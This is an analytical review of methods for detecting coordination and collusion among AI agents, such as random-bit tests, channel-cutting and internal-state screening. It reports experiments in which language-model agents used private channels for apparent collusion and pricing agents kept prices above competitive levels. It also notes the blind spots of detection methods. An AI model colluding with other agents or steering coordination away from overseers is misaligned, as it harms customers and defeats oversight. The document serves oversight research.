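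Identical agents usually fail at this game. If the target is 137 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range, they alternate between 13 and 14, for totals of 130 and 140. To succeed, seven must guess 14 and three must guess 13. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and advice to search by halving. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

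Riedl's main measure was synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, split the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

The redundant part is available from either source, each unique part from only one source, and the synergistic part only from both together. For example, if two people each flip a coin and a light comes on only when the coins differ, neither coin alone carries any information about the light, but together they determine it. All of the information is synergistic even though the two people never interact, so synergy alone isn't evidence of contact. The data provide only three equations for the four parts, so the amount of synergy also depends on how the researcher defines redundancy.

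One of Riedl's tests measured how much synergistic information two agents' current guesses carried about their next pair of guesses. Another measured how well three agents' guesses predicted the whole group's next error. A third measured whether the group's error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did. On that third test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, but the p-values combined across all groups were highly significant.

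Riedl compared the results with two kinds of surrogate data. The first shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but destroys stable roles, such as one agent always guessing high. The paper describes the second in two ways. The main text describes shifting the agents' records in time relative to each other, which destroys their alignment. The appendix describes cutting the game into short blocks of rounds and shuffling the blocks for all agents together, which keeps simultaneous guesses aligned and destroys only the longer sequence. If the records were shifted, synergy above the surrogate level could come from the feedback that all the agents received at the same moment. If the blocks were shuffled, it could come from any regular progression through the game, including ten agents narrowing their ranges in parallel.

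Riedl therefore also removed the expected progression from the data before testing, by subtracting either a straight-line trend or the behaviour of simple programs that only search by halving. The choice of method reversed the results for pairs of agents. The table gives p-values, with guesses sorted into three levels for the tests of pairs.

| Test | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
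|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy between pairs, straight-line trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| Synergy between pairs, halving search removed | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | 0.97 | 0.85 | below 10⁻¹³ |

Riedl prefers the halving baseline, which seems right because a halving search takes large steps at first and then small ones, and a straight line can't describe that. But 0.025 is modest evidence in a study with so many tests. The last row is much stronger evidence. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the instruction to think about others very probably changed how the agents' guesses fitted together, though it didn't significantly change how often the groups succeeded.

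It is less clear how much of this was direct coordination. The feedback is a common input, since all ten agents receive the same message and can respond to it in the same way. It is also a channel between them, because the message depends on every agent's guess. If one agent raises its guess, the total may change from too low to too high, and the other nine will then lower theirs. The channel carries at most one bit per round and doesn't reveal who guessed what, but agents can still adjust to each other through it. Even the simple halving programs do this, so subtracting their behaviour removes some of the channel's effect as well as the common input's.

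Neither kind of surrogate data can separate the two roles of the feedback. One way to separate them would be to give ten agents the recorded feedback from another group. The agents would still share an input, but their guesses could no longer affect it.

### Comparing internal states

Agents' internal states might distinguish contact from shared training even if their actions don't. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, by Berg, Schneider and Bailey, tested this on small neural networks. The method records the activity inside each agent and estimates each pair's mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It then splits the agents into two sets with as little mutual information between them as possible.

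As a negative control, the researchers used the twelve separately trained agents described earlier, which agreed with others in their group 98.4% of the time without exchanging any information. Two standard clustering methods applied to the agents' actions identified all three groups perfectly, and so would have wrongly indicated coordination. To measure internal states, the researchers gave each agent its own random inputs. When the agents were then split into two sets, mutual information was only 1.01 times as high within the sets as between them, and the split didn't isolate any of the groups. When all the agents received the same inputs, the false groups reappeared in their internal states.

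The control clearly shows how much a shared input can affect the clustering of actions, but it provides little evidence about the advantage of examining agents' internal states, because the clustering of actions used shared inputs while the successful test of internal states used independent ones. When separately trained agents have independent inputs and no communication channel, their actions are independent too, so clustering those actions should also have found no real groups.

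The experiments in which the method did find groups have a related problem. The agents in these experiments earned rewards for matching the others in their group, but members of a group also received the same randomly chosen target as an input. Each agent was a simple network whose internal state depended only on its inputs and training. If the agents had received separate inputs, including separate targets, their states would also have been independent, and the method would have missed groups that had been trained to act together.

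Berg, Schneider and Bailey acknowledge that mutual information can't by itself distinguish direct interaction from common inputs or shared prompts. It also can't show which agent influenced which, and measuring it pair by pair can miss patterns that involve three or more agents. When all pairs have similar values, the method's division of agents into groups becomes unstable. The language-model tests used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the "agents" were four names in a text, not separate programs. When the text assigned the names to teams but described people from different teams working together, the method grouped them by team label. The researchers recommend using it for screening, then running closer causal or behavioural checks on whatever it flags. Outside investigators usually can't use it on commercial models because they can't see the models' internal states.

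Giving agents independent inputs is more useful when they can still communicate. Suppose two trading agents run the same model and share a message board, but each reads its own randomly drawn, invented headlines. Because the headlines are unrelated, the shared model gives the agents no reason to sell at the same moments. If their sales still coincide more often than expected by chance, either information passed between them or they have another common input, such as the clock.

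## Changing one agent or cutting the channel

Giving each agent its own invented headlines is an intervention, a deliberate change to one agent, input or channel to see what else changes. Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the recorded data equally well. For example, two of the earlier models produced the same scatter plot, but forcing X up by 1 raises Y by 0.5 if X acts on Y and leaves Y unchanged if the news drives both. The results differ because the news no longer determines X once the investigator sets it.

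The investigator doesn't have to take over the first agent completely. Suppose a coin flip decides, each minute, whether that agent sells one unit more or one unit less than it otherwise would. The second agent's average sales will differ by 1 between the two kinds of minute if X acts on Y, and by 0 if the agents share only the news. With 100 minutes of data, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so the two models are easy to tell apart. The changes have to be random, because an investigator who chose to add sales when the news was bad would make the news a common cause again.

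The same experiment can find a link that doesn't show up as a correlation. The agent that sold on bad news but bought half of whatever it saw the other sell had zero correlation with the other agent. In that case, the coin flip would produce a difference of −1. The coin flip tests only one direction, though. To find out whether the first agent responds to the second agent's sales, the investigator would have to change those sales.

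### A random bit that only one agent receives

Forcing a trading agent to sell costs money and may move the price for everyone else. It is cheaper to give agent A information that agent B has no legitimate way of getting. On each trial, the investigator draws a random bit and puts it in A's prompt. The bit might indicate which of two assets A's owner prefers. The investigator doesn't give B the bit, asks B to choose between the same two assets, and counts how often B's choice matches the bit.

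Shared training can't explain excess matches, because the bit didn't exist when the developer trained the model. A shared headline or schedule can't explain them either, because the bit is independent of both.

The test also needs no isolated baseline. If no information about the bit reaches B, a fair bit will match B's choice half the time, whatever that choice is. This remains true if B always picks the same asset, or if it repeats its last choice for fifty trials in a row. Suppose that B matches on 120 of 200 trials:

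$$z=\frac{120-100}{\sqrt{200\times 0.5\times 0.5}}=2.8$$

By chance, a count at least this high would occur about once in 350 tests. If B acts on the bit in some trials and chooses independently of it in the rest, a match rate of 60% means B acted on the bit in about a fifth of all trials (95% confidence interval: 6% to 34%).

This is good evidence that information about the bit reached B, but it doesn't show how. A may have posted a message, or bought the asset and moved a price that B reads. If both agents run on the same server, A may have taken longer to respond when the bit was 1. The result also doesn't show that either agent intended to communicate. To find the route, the investigator can close the suspected channels one at a time and repeat the test.

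The bit may even have reached B without going through A. The program that runs the test might write the bit to a log that both agents can open, or it might use the same random seed to generate the bit and a trial number that it shows to B. The shared seed could easily matter, since the agents studied by Ezaki and colleagues often based their choices on an identifier in the prompt. One check is to run extra trials in which the program draws a bit but doesn't give it to A. If B still matches the bit much more than half the time, the program is leaking it to B.

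A count near 100 is harder to interpret. With 200 trials, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a channel that works on 20% of trials, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting one that works on 10%. More trials would improve those chances, but a null result would still apply only to the conditions of the test. The test could still miss a channel if B has no use for the bit, if the agents communicate only when a task is difficult, or if B responds through an action that nobody recorded.

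### Signals that change the receiver and signals that don't

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent signals if its messages are statistically related to what it has observed or what it does. Another agent listens if a different message would have changed its behaviour. Signalling is easier to study than listening, and one can occur without the other.

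In one experiment, pairs of small neural networks learned to play a game in which both agents act simultaneously and a payoff table determines what each earns. The payoffs changed at random every round, and the agents exchanged symbols before acting. In an example with two actions, one agent's symbols came to clearly indicate its next action. Anyone reading the log would probably have concluded that the agent was announcing its moves.

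The researchers then trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The sender's original messages could no longer affect the other agent, but they were still about as closely related to the sender's own actions, scoring 0.198 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.202 before. In the original experiment, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of games with two actions, and in 99.9% of games with eight.

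The messages were a by-product of the network design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the message reflected the action. When the researchers gave each agent separate networks for the two, the measure fell to 0.028. Similarly, finding that one trading agent's posts predict its own trades does not show that any other agent acts on those posts.

To test whether an agent is listening, Lowe and colleagues recommend replacing one message with another and measuring the change in the receiver's behaviour. They advise against relying on whether the agents do worse when the channel is deleted, because a neural network may perform badly on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages were useless. The random bit works in much the same way as replacing a message, since A's prompt looks equally normal with a 0 or a 1.

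The comparison also has to hold the situation fixed. In another of their examples, one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other chooses the best reply. Because the best reply depends on payoffs that change every round, the announcements and replies are unrelated over many rounds, even though the second agent uses every message. If agent B buys on a 1 in a rising market and sells on a 1 in a falling one, an investigator who pools the two markets may find no link between the messages and B's actions.

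### Four agents and a store they were not told they shared

Researchers can sometimes cut a channel without giving the agents unfamiliar input, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did in the private-store experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Two GPT-6 Astra agents each held half of a calculation. In both the original version and the replication, they almost always found the joint answer when they shared a store and never did when each had a private one. The prompts and tools stayed the same, so the agents lost only access to each other's entries.

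An agent had up to 20 steps, and at each one it could list the names in the store, read an entry, write an entry or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as a way to avoid repeating intermediate work. Entries didn't show who had written them. In one run the researchers describe, all four agents listed the store and found it empty, then each saved its own result. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. Each of them listed the store again and saw the name of the quantity it was missing, which its task had mentioned. It then read the other agent's number, multiplied it by its own and submitted the product.

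The prompt also included the ordinary advice to "check your workspace again before submitting". The table shows what happened when the researchers removed those words. Each cell gives the number of runs out of 50 in the original version, then in the replication.

| GPT-6 Astra | At least one half saved | An agent read another's entry | Both agents right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 49, 47 |
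| Shared store, advice removed | 28, 23 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Private stores | 50, 50 | Impossible | 0, 0 |
| Private stores, advice removed | 27, 20 | Impossible | 0, 0 |

The step logs show why the drop occurred. Every agent that held half of the calculation looked at the store at its first step, when the store was still empty. With the advice, 99 of 100 such agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the replication listed the entries again after their partner had saved something, and then read the partner's number. Without the advice, the agents were less likely to save their half, and none listed the entries again after their partner had saved something.

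Nothing in the advice suggests that there is a partner. But when the prompt omitted it, one agent read another's entry in one run out of 50, even though the shared store was just as open as in the other runs. An investigator who happened to leave the advice out might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra agents don't coordinate through a shared store.

Other models failed for a different reason. In the shared-store runs with the advice, at least one Claude Sonnet 5 agent saved its half in only 10 of 50 runs, and in 9 of 50 in the replication. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never saved theirs in 100 earlier runs of the original version. To test whether these models would use a partner's result if one was available, the researchers put both halves in the store before the run started. Both Claude Sonnet 5 agents then got the right answer in 48 of 50 runs in one set and all 50 in another, and both Gemini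 agents did so in every run. Seeding the store also removed the need to wait or look twice, so the failure to save results may not have been the only obstacle.

A random-bit test on two Claude Sonnet 5 agents would therefore often find nothing, because the first agent would seldom write the bit down. The second agent might still respond if its partner did write it down. It is unknown whether it would respond to a partner running a different model, because every run used four copies of the same model.

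### Reads that were not coordination

A raw count of how often agents read one another's entries can overstate coordination. The GPT-5 nano agents that overwrote each other's values appeared to share information in 17 of 50 runs, but excluding reads of names the reader had used itself lowers the count to 2.

An agent can also read another agent's entry and ignore it. In one GPT-6 Astra run, two agents with unrelated problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One of them read the entry back and got 77, the other agent's answer. It noted that the value was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. The entry carried information about the agent that wrote it but didn't change what the agent that read it submitted.

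It is less clear whether agents ever saved a result so that another agent would find it. Agents saved their halves about as often in private stores as in shared ones, which Abrahamsson and colleagues count as evidence against this, though they accept that it doesn't show whether any agent considered signalling. But I would expect equal rates whether or not agents were signalling, since the prompts were the same and an agent hoping for a reader would have written in both kinds of store.

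A search of the agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. It covered 381 agents that held half of a calculation and had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. Most seem to have been looking up a quantity the task had named.

### What the replication changed

A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the system from a written protocol, without access to the original code. For the comparisons of shared and private stores, the two researchers fixed the design in advance. Each sent the other a digital fingerprint of their results before either saw the other's data, so neither could change their results afterwards without being caught. Their GPT-6 Astra results were almost identical.

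Results for some other models depended on details unrelated to coordination. In the replication's first set of runs, the program rejected any reply with text before the command. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote such text, which made all 50 of its runs invalid. With the original prompts and a more tolerant program, its agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs.

GPT-5.4 mini agents read one another's entries in 33 of 50 runs in the original version but in only 6 of 29 valid runs in the replication. The replication accessed the model through a different service, where the model often put several commands in one reply. The program rejected these replies, about half of which began with a command to save something. It therefore removed many agents that were about to leave a result for their partner, which made the model look less inclined to share in the remaining runs.

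The wording of the task may also matter. When the second researcher wrote new prompts, GPT-6 Astra's joint success fell to 13 of 50 runs. Those runs also used a lower reasoning setting, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

### Adding a private channel

An investigator can also open a new channel and see whether the agents' behaviour changes. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *COLOSSEUM* with teams of agents that shared a goal, such as dividing up software tasks without duplicating work. All the agents could talk on a public channel. In some runs, the researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. They tested 19 models on the same ten random seeds with and without the private channel.

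A language model rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's.

| Measure | Average change with the private channel | 95% confidence interval |
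|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Pair's advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The private channel clearly raised the ratings, but its effect on actions could have been zero or negative. The paper's abstract says that most models show a propensity to collude under this test. For actions, the basis for this claim is that 11 of the 19 models had a higher advantage with the channel than without it. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in at least 11 models about a third of the time.

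The researchers ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 seeds and found an increase of 2.18 in its advantage, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They describe this result as exploratory. They chose the model because its advantage was high in the first experiment, so the estimate is probably too high if the 50 seeds include the original ten.

The rise in the ratings may not indicate much collusion either. In an example from the private channel, one agent claims a task and suggests that the two "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which is what the whole team was supposed to do. On one of the rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. An average rise of half a point could come from ordinary planning moving to a private channel.

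Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of being able to talk more. A third condition in which the pair gets the same extra channel, but every other agent can read it, could help.

### When the investigator does not run the agents

An outside investigator can't put a random bit in an agent's prompt, but sometimes an event changes one agent, input or channel for reasons unrelated to what the agents are doing. This natural experiment can replace the random bit, as long as nothing else affecting the other agent changed at the same time.

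An outage is most useful when it stops agent A but not agent B. If B reacts to A's sales, its behaviour should change while A is offline. If both agents are only reacting to the same headlines, B should carry on as before. This assumes that the outage doesn't also disable B's tools or news feed, and that its timing is unrelated to the market. The second assumption may be wrong if big news sends so many users to a provider that its service fails.

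Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with the public records of trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. The number was still low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Bots that were already running kept trading as usual.

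To rule out other explanations, Wu adjusted for the day of the week and the month, and, in a separate hourly analysis, for the date and time of day. Wu also checked contracts unrelated to trading. Their numbers didn't fall, so the drop was probably not just a quiet day on the blockchain.

These results suggest that an outage can't always reveal whether a shared AI model made bots act alike. The model may have written similar code for two bots months earlier. That code keeps running when the model is offline, so the bots would keep acting alike during the outage.

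Wu also can't see which provider each operator uses or whether it switches to another during an outage. Suppose half of the operators use the affected provider and half of those switch. Even if those who didn't switch stopped work completely, the total would fall by only 25%.

A fault that hits every agent at once leaves no unaffected agent for comparison. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a configuration change that left a group of trading agents without working stop-losses for 13 days in August. The period included the largest upward move in the sample, so any change in the agents' behaviour could have come from the market instead of the fault.

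Excluding the 30 affected trades changed one agent's summed returns from +9.9 to −4.7 percentage points. The study's main analysis includes them because dropping a period after seeing its results is a form of selection. For the same reason, an investigator should decide which outages to use before looking at how the agents behaved during them.

An intervention may also change two things at once. Li used a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook in early February 2026 to test whether irregular posting was a sign of human prompting. But the restart also reset every agent's login, so an agent's return depended on its owner as well as its schedule. The paper is also inconsistent about which agents came back first. In one passage, it was the agents with irregular timing, and in another, regular agents resumed before human operators returned. The shutdown therefore provides little support for Li's method.

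Staggered updates can be more informative. Suppose a provider moves agent A to a new version of its model on Monday and agent B a week later, and the new version sells more readily. B's sales should rise in the second week if the agents share only the model, but should start to rise in the first week if B follows A.

The market may have changed that week too, so the investigator needs a comparison group of similar agents that are also waiting for the update but have no contact with A. If B's sales rise from 100 to 130 per thousand minutes while the comparison group's rise from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of A on B is 10 sales per thousand minutes. This assumes that B would otherwise have followed the same trend as the group. The investigator also needs the update dates, which a provider may not publish.

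Changes to shared instructions work the same way if they reach agents at different times. Moltbook's new instruction files applied to the whole platform, but each agent received a new file only when it next checked in, which in the first days could take four hours or more. If agents that still had the old file began to follow the new rules during that gap, they probably picked them up from other agents' posts. To test this, researchers would need a log of when each agent downloaded the file, and would have to assume that agents that check in early don't differ in other ways from those that check in late.

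## Coordination without messages

Two agents can sometimes coordinate even with no channel between them. Suppose two trading agents each earn a bonus whenever they sell in the same minute, and both know this. Each might sell at the top of the hour because it expects the other to do the same. No information passes between them, so the random-bit test would find nothing. Yet shared training alone doesn't explain the match, because without the bonus neither agent would have a reason to wait for the top of the hour.

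An investigator who asks only whether agents communicated or merely share training will miss such tacit coordination.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people solve such problems. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Hundreds of other places would have worked as well, but each person could expect the other to notice the station. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, and the number 100 in the earlier number-picking game is another example.

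In another of his games, two people win a prize if both name heads or both name tails, and most people name heads. If they instead win only by naming different sides, the game is formally the same, because swapping the labels on one player's coin turns one version into the other. But as Ballestero and colleagues point out, two identical players have no basis for deciding which of them should take heads. If both name heads, as most people do in the first version, they lose.

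A player who picks at random from n options matches a partner with probability 1/n. If the options are the twelve months, a random pick wins the matching game 8% of the time and the differing game 92% of the time. Two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would win every matching game and lose every differing one.

### Changing only the payoff from matching

Ballestero and colleagues used this contrast to separate the similarity agents show by default from the changes they make when rewarded for matching or differing. They asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a colour, a flower or a city. One version asked only for a valid answer. A second promised a reward if another participant of the same type gave the same answer, and a third promised a reward if the answers differed. Each model answered every question 50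 times in each version, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Who answered | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

When rewarded for matching, copies of a model matched far more often than people did, but the gap was already there without the reward. The reward raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies and 17 for people, although the copies had less room to improve.

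The reward also changed which answers the models gave. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 in 5.8% of cases, but when rewarded for matching, they chose it in 78.8%. If the reward had only strengthened their existing habits, they would have settled on their usual favourite instead, so they appear to have been searching for a focal point.

Agreement between copies rose in 12 of the 16 models when matching was rewarded, but fell in three. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% or 93% of the time whatever the reward. The wording may explain some of these exceptions, because only the prompts with a reward included an instruction to think thoroughly. For 14 of the models, the researchers added that instruction to the prompt without a reward, and agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Measured from this lower baseline, the reward for matching raised agreement by about 28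 points instead of 16, and the reward for differing lowered it by about 19 instead of 31.

An investigator can run the same test on two trading agents by closing the channels between them, keeping their models and inputs fixed, and changing only what they earn by matching. With 200 independent trials under each payoff, a rise from 58% to 72% would be about three standard errors. However, the new payoff must not make any action more attractive in itself. A bonus for selling together gives each agent a reason to sell, so they might match more often without taking each other into account. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, no answer was better than any other until a partner was involved. Because wording alone can shift agreement by 12 points, the comparison prompt should also mention a reward, but one that doesn't depend on the other agent.

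If changing the incentive doesn't change how often agents match, they may be following a shared habit, as Gemma 3 seems to, or they may be trying to adjust and failing. When the task rewarded different answers, the models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, then picked the same obscure thing. They could have done better, since copies matched only 12% of the time when the researchers told them to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random.

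Changing what agents know about their partner is a less useful test. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they faced an identical copy, the models' written reasoning changed noticeably, but agreement moved only about 2 points in the rewarded direction.

### Copies and strangers

The evidence is mixed on whether copies of a model coordinate well and different models coordinate badly. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to cooperate without being able to agree on a method beforehand.

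In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. Either player can instead stop playing and receive a point or less. The light works perfectly if both players take "on" to mean cat, or if both take it to mean dog, but they have to agree on the meaning without using the light.

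In one version, five leading models each wrote programs that could play both roles.

| Who wrote the programs for Alice and Bob | Average score |
|---|---|
| One program plays both roles | 9.75 |
| The same model, in two separate attempts | 2.41 |
| Two different models | −0.51 |

A program coordinated well with itself, but often not with another program by the same model. Scores for programs from separate attempts also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with each other and GPT-5.2's scored 9.54, while Claude Opus 4.5's scored −7.50. Each of these figures comes from only three pairs of programs, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, running on the same model does not guarantee that two agents can read each other's signals.

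Agents that chose their moves during play, instead of writing a program, also struggled. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, both below the guaranteed 5. In one failed game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro assumed that "on" would usually mean cat, while GPT-5.2 said it would naturally mean dog. Agents did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. In Alice's role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information and about 5% of the time with it. When it was told and left the wall in place, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

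Sharing an instruction helped the agents more than sharing a model did. Hayler and colleagues added the same short rule to every agent's prompt, telling it to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. All pairings of four models then scored exactly 5, though each pairing played only five games.

How well models coordinate also depends on the kind of question. Aharon and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose an option because of its position, such as first in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Two agents that see the options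 in different orders won't match that way. The open-ended questions used by Ballestero and colleagues had no list, which may be one reason models beat people on them.

### When acting alike is the failure

Some tasks require agents to act differently. Hayler and colleagues mention two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and both hesitated, each yielding to the other. A measure based only on similarity would have rated the cars as perfectly coordinated, even though one needed to go while the other waited.

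The standard model of this problem is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the original version by the economist Brian Arthur. Each week, people decide separately whether to go to the bar, knowing only how many went in past weeks. They enjoy going if few enough others come, and regret it if the bar is too crowded.

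Suppose four agents share a resource that can serve two of them at once, and all follow the same rule: go unless there was a crowd last time. All four go in the first round, none in the second, and all four again in the third. If they coordinated perfectly and each went half the time, exactly two would go in every round. Attendance would then have no variance, so by the formula used earlier for the seven trading models, the average correlation between pairs would be −1/3.

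| How the four agents decide | Average correlation | Rounds with too many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two take odd rounds, two take even rounds | −0.33 | 0% |
| Each flips a coin | 0 | 31% |
| All apply the same rule to the same history | 1 | 50% |

The most similar agents do worst, and the agents that coordinate have a negative average correlation.

In experiments with language models, groups of four overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds when they ran on larger models and in 53.8% when they ran on smaller ones. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* suggests that similar reasoning over the same recent history may have synchronized the agents. Synchronization can't fully explain the larger models' rate. An overload takes at least three agents, so an average of at least 2.17 must have tried to use the resource each round. If each agent had tried half the time, the average would have been 2 and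 the overload rate at most 67%, however strongly their choices depended on one another. The larger models therefore tried too often, and may also have tried at the same times. The groups also differed in ways other than model size, so the size comparison is uncertain.

Runs with three agents and capacity for only one support the same conclusion. When all three were told to be optimistic, they overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, yet the paper's measure of diversity implies a typical correlation of only about 0.06 between them. Three independent agents that each went 80% of the time would have overloaded it about as often. The measure also counts the correlation as zero if an agent goes in every round, so a shared habit that never varies would not show up as correlation, as with the identifiers created in the same millisecond.

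Similarity among agents does less harm when the resource they use is abundant. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that overload falls to near zero in that case.

Letting agents see more of one another's behaviour can make crowding worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play El Farol and five other games without sending messages. Each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The researchers then added up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. As the number of links rose, the group's earnings tended to fall in El Farol and in two games where agents could gain by free-riding. Earnings tended to rise or stay the same in the three games where individual and group interests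 broadly agreed.

These links are channels, because they carry information about one agent's actions to another. Even the attendance figure in the original El Farol game is a weak channel, like the feedback in Riedl's guessing game. Agents that exchange no messages may therefore still be in contact.

### High prices without an agreement

Competing sellers are always in contact in this way, because each can see what the others charge, or at least how much it earns when they charge it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple learning programs can reach prices above the competitive level with no other contact. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much each price will earn, usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. They learned to respond to a price cut with a period of low prices and then return to high ones, much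 as a cartel might punish a member that cheats.

Banchio and Mantegazza show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that high prices don't require punishment. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 8 if both choose high and 4 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, that seller earns 10 and the other earns 1. The low price earns more whatever the rival does.

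While both programs charge the high price, each one's estimate for it settles near 8. Occasional experiments with the low price earn 10, so the estimate for the low price climbs until one program switches. The other's profit drops, and it soon switches too. Both now earn 4, and the estimate for the low price falls quickly because they use it almost all the time. They rarely try the high price, so they are slow to learn that it would now earn only 1. Its estimate stays well above 4, and both programs return to the high price.

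The programs experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both programs' prices, so their estimates are wrong in the same way at the same time. These correlated errors come from the market, not from shared training. The cycle disappears if a program updates all its estimates at the same speed, for example by calculating what the price it didn't choose would have earned.

An investigator who can run the pricing programs could replace one of them with a seller that never changes its price. Banchio and Mantegazza note that their programs always learn the best response to fixed behaviour, which here is the low price. If the remaining program keeps charging the high price, the cause is more likely to be its own design than the other seller's reactions.

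Language models can also set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as Fish and colleagues found in experiments summarised in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when two agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent gives less weight to the profits it would lose later by undercutting now.

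Sellers that coordinate don't always behave alike, either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different products, although they couldn't send each other messages. An investigator looking for similar behaviour would have seen the firms become less alike.

Some evidence from real markets comes from a study of German petrol stations, cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). In local markets with two competing firms, profit margins increased once both firms were using pricing software, but not when only one was. If the software had only helped each firm set better prices, a single adopter should also have gained, so the result suggests that the programs affected each other. But the firms chose when to adopt the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. Margins alone also can't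 show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or fell into the cycle that Banchio and Mantegazza describe.

### What US antitrust law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so whoever brings a case has to prove some kind of agreement. Parallel conduct, such as prices that move together, does not by itself prove one. The Supreme Court held this in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), where several film distributors had each refused to supply new films to a suburban cinema. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that a lawsuit alleging parallel conduct must also allege facts that suggest an agreement, or a judge can dismiss it at the start.

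Lawyers call the further evidence "plus factors". A common one is conduct that would have cost a firm money unless its rivals did the same. Courts also look for a motive to conspire and for signs of contact, such as a meeting shortly before a price rise. Direct messages between the rivals are not essential. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight distributors the same letter, which demanded certain terms and named all eight as recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Court held that an agreement could be inferred without direct evidence that they had spoken to one another.

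A pricing tool might serve the same purpose as that letter if each firm adopted it on the understanding that its rivals would use it the same way. The comparison would be weaker if the firms merely happened to buy the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* quotes a Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". If the programs in such a cartel also exchanged no messages, a court might find no agreement.

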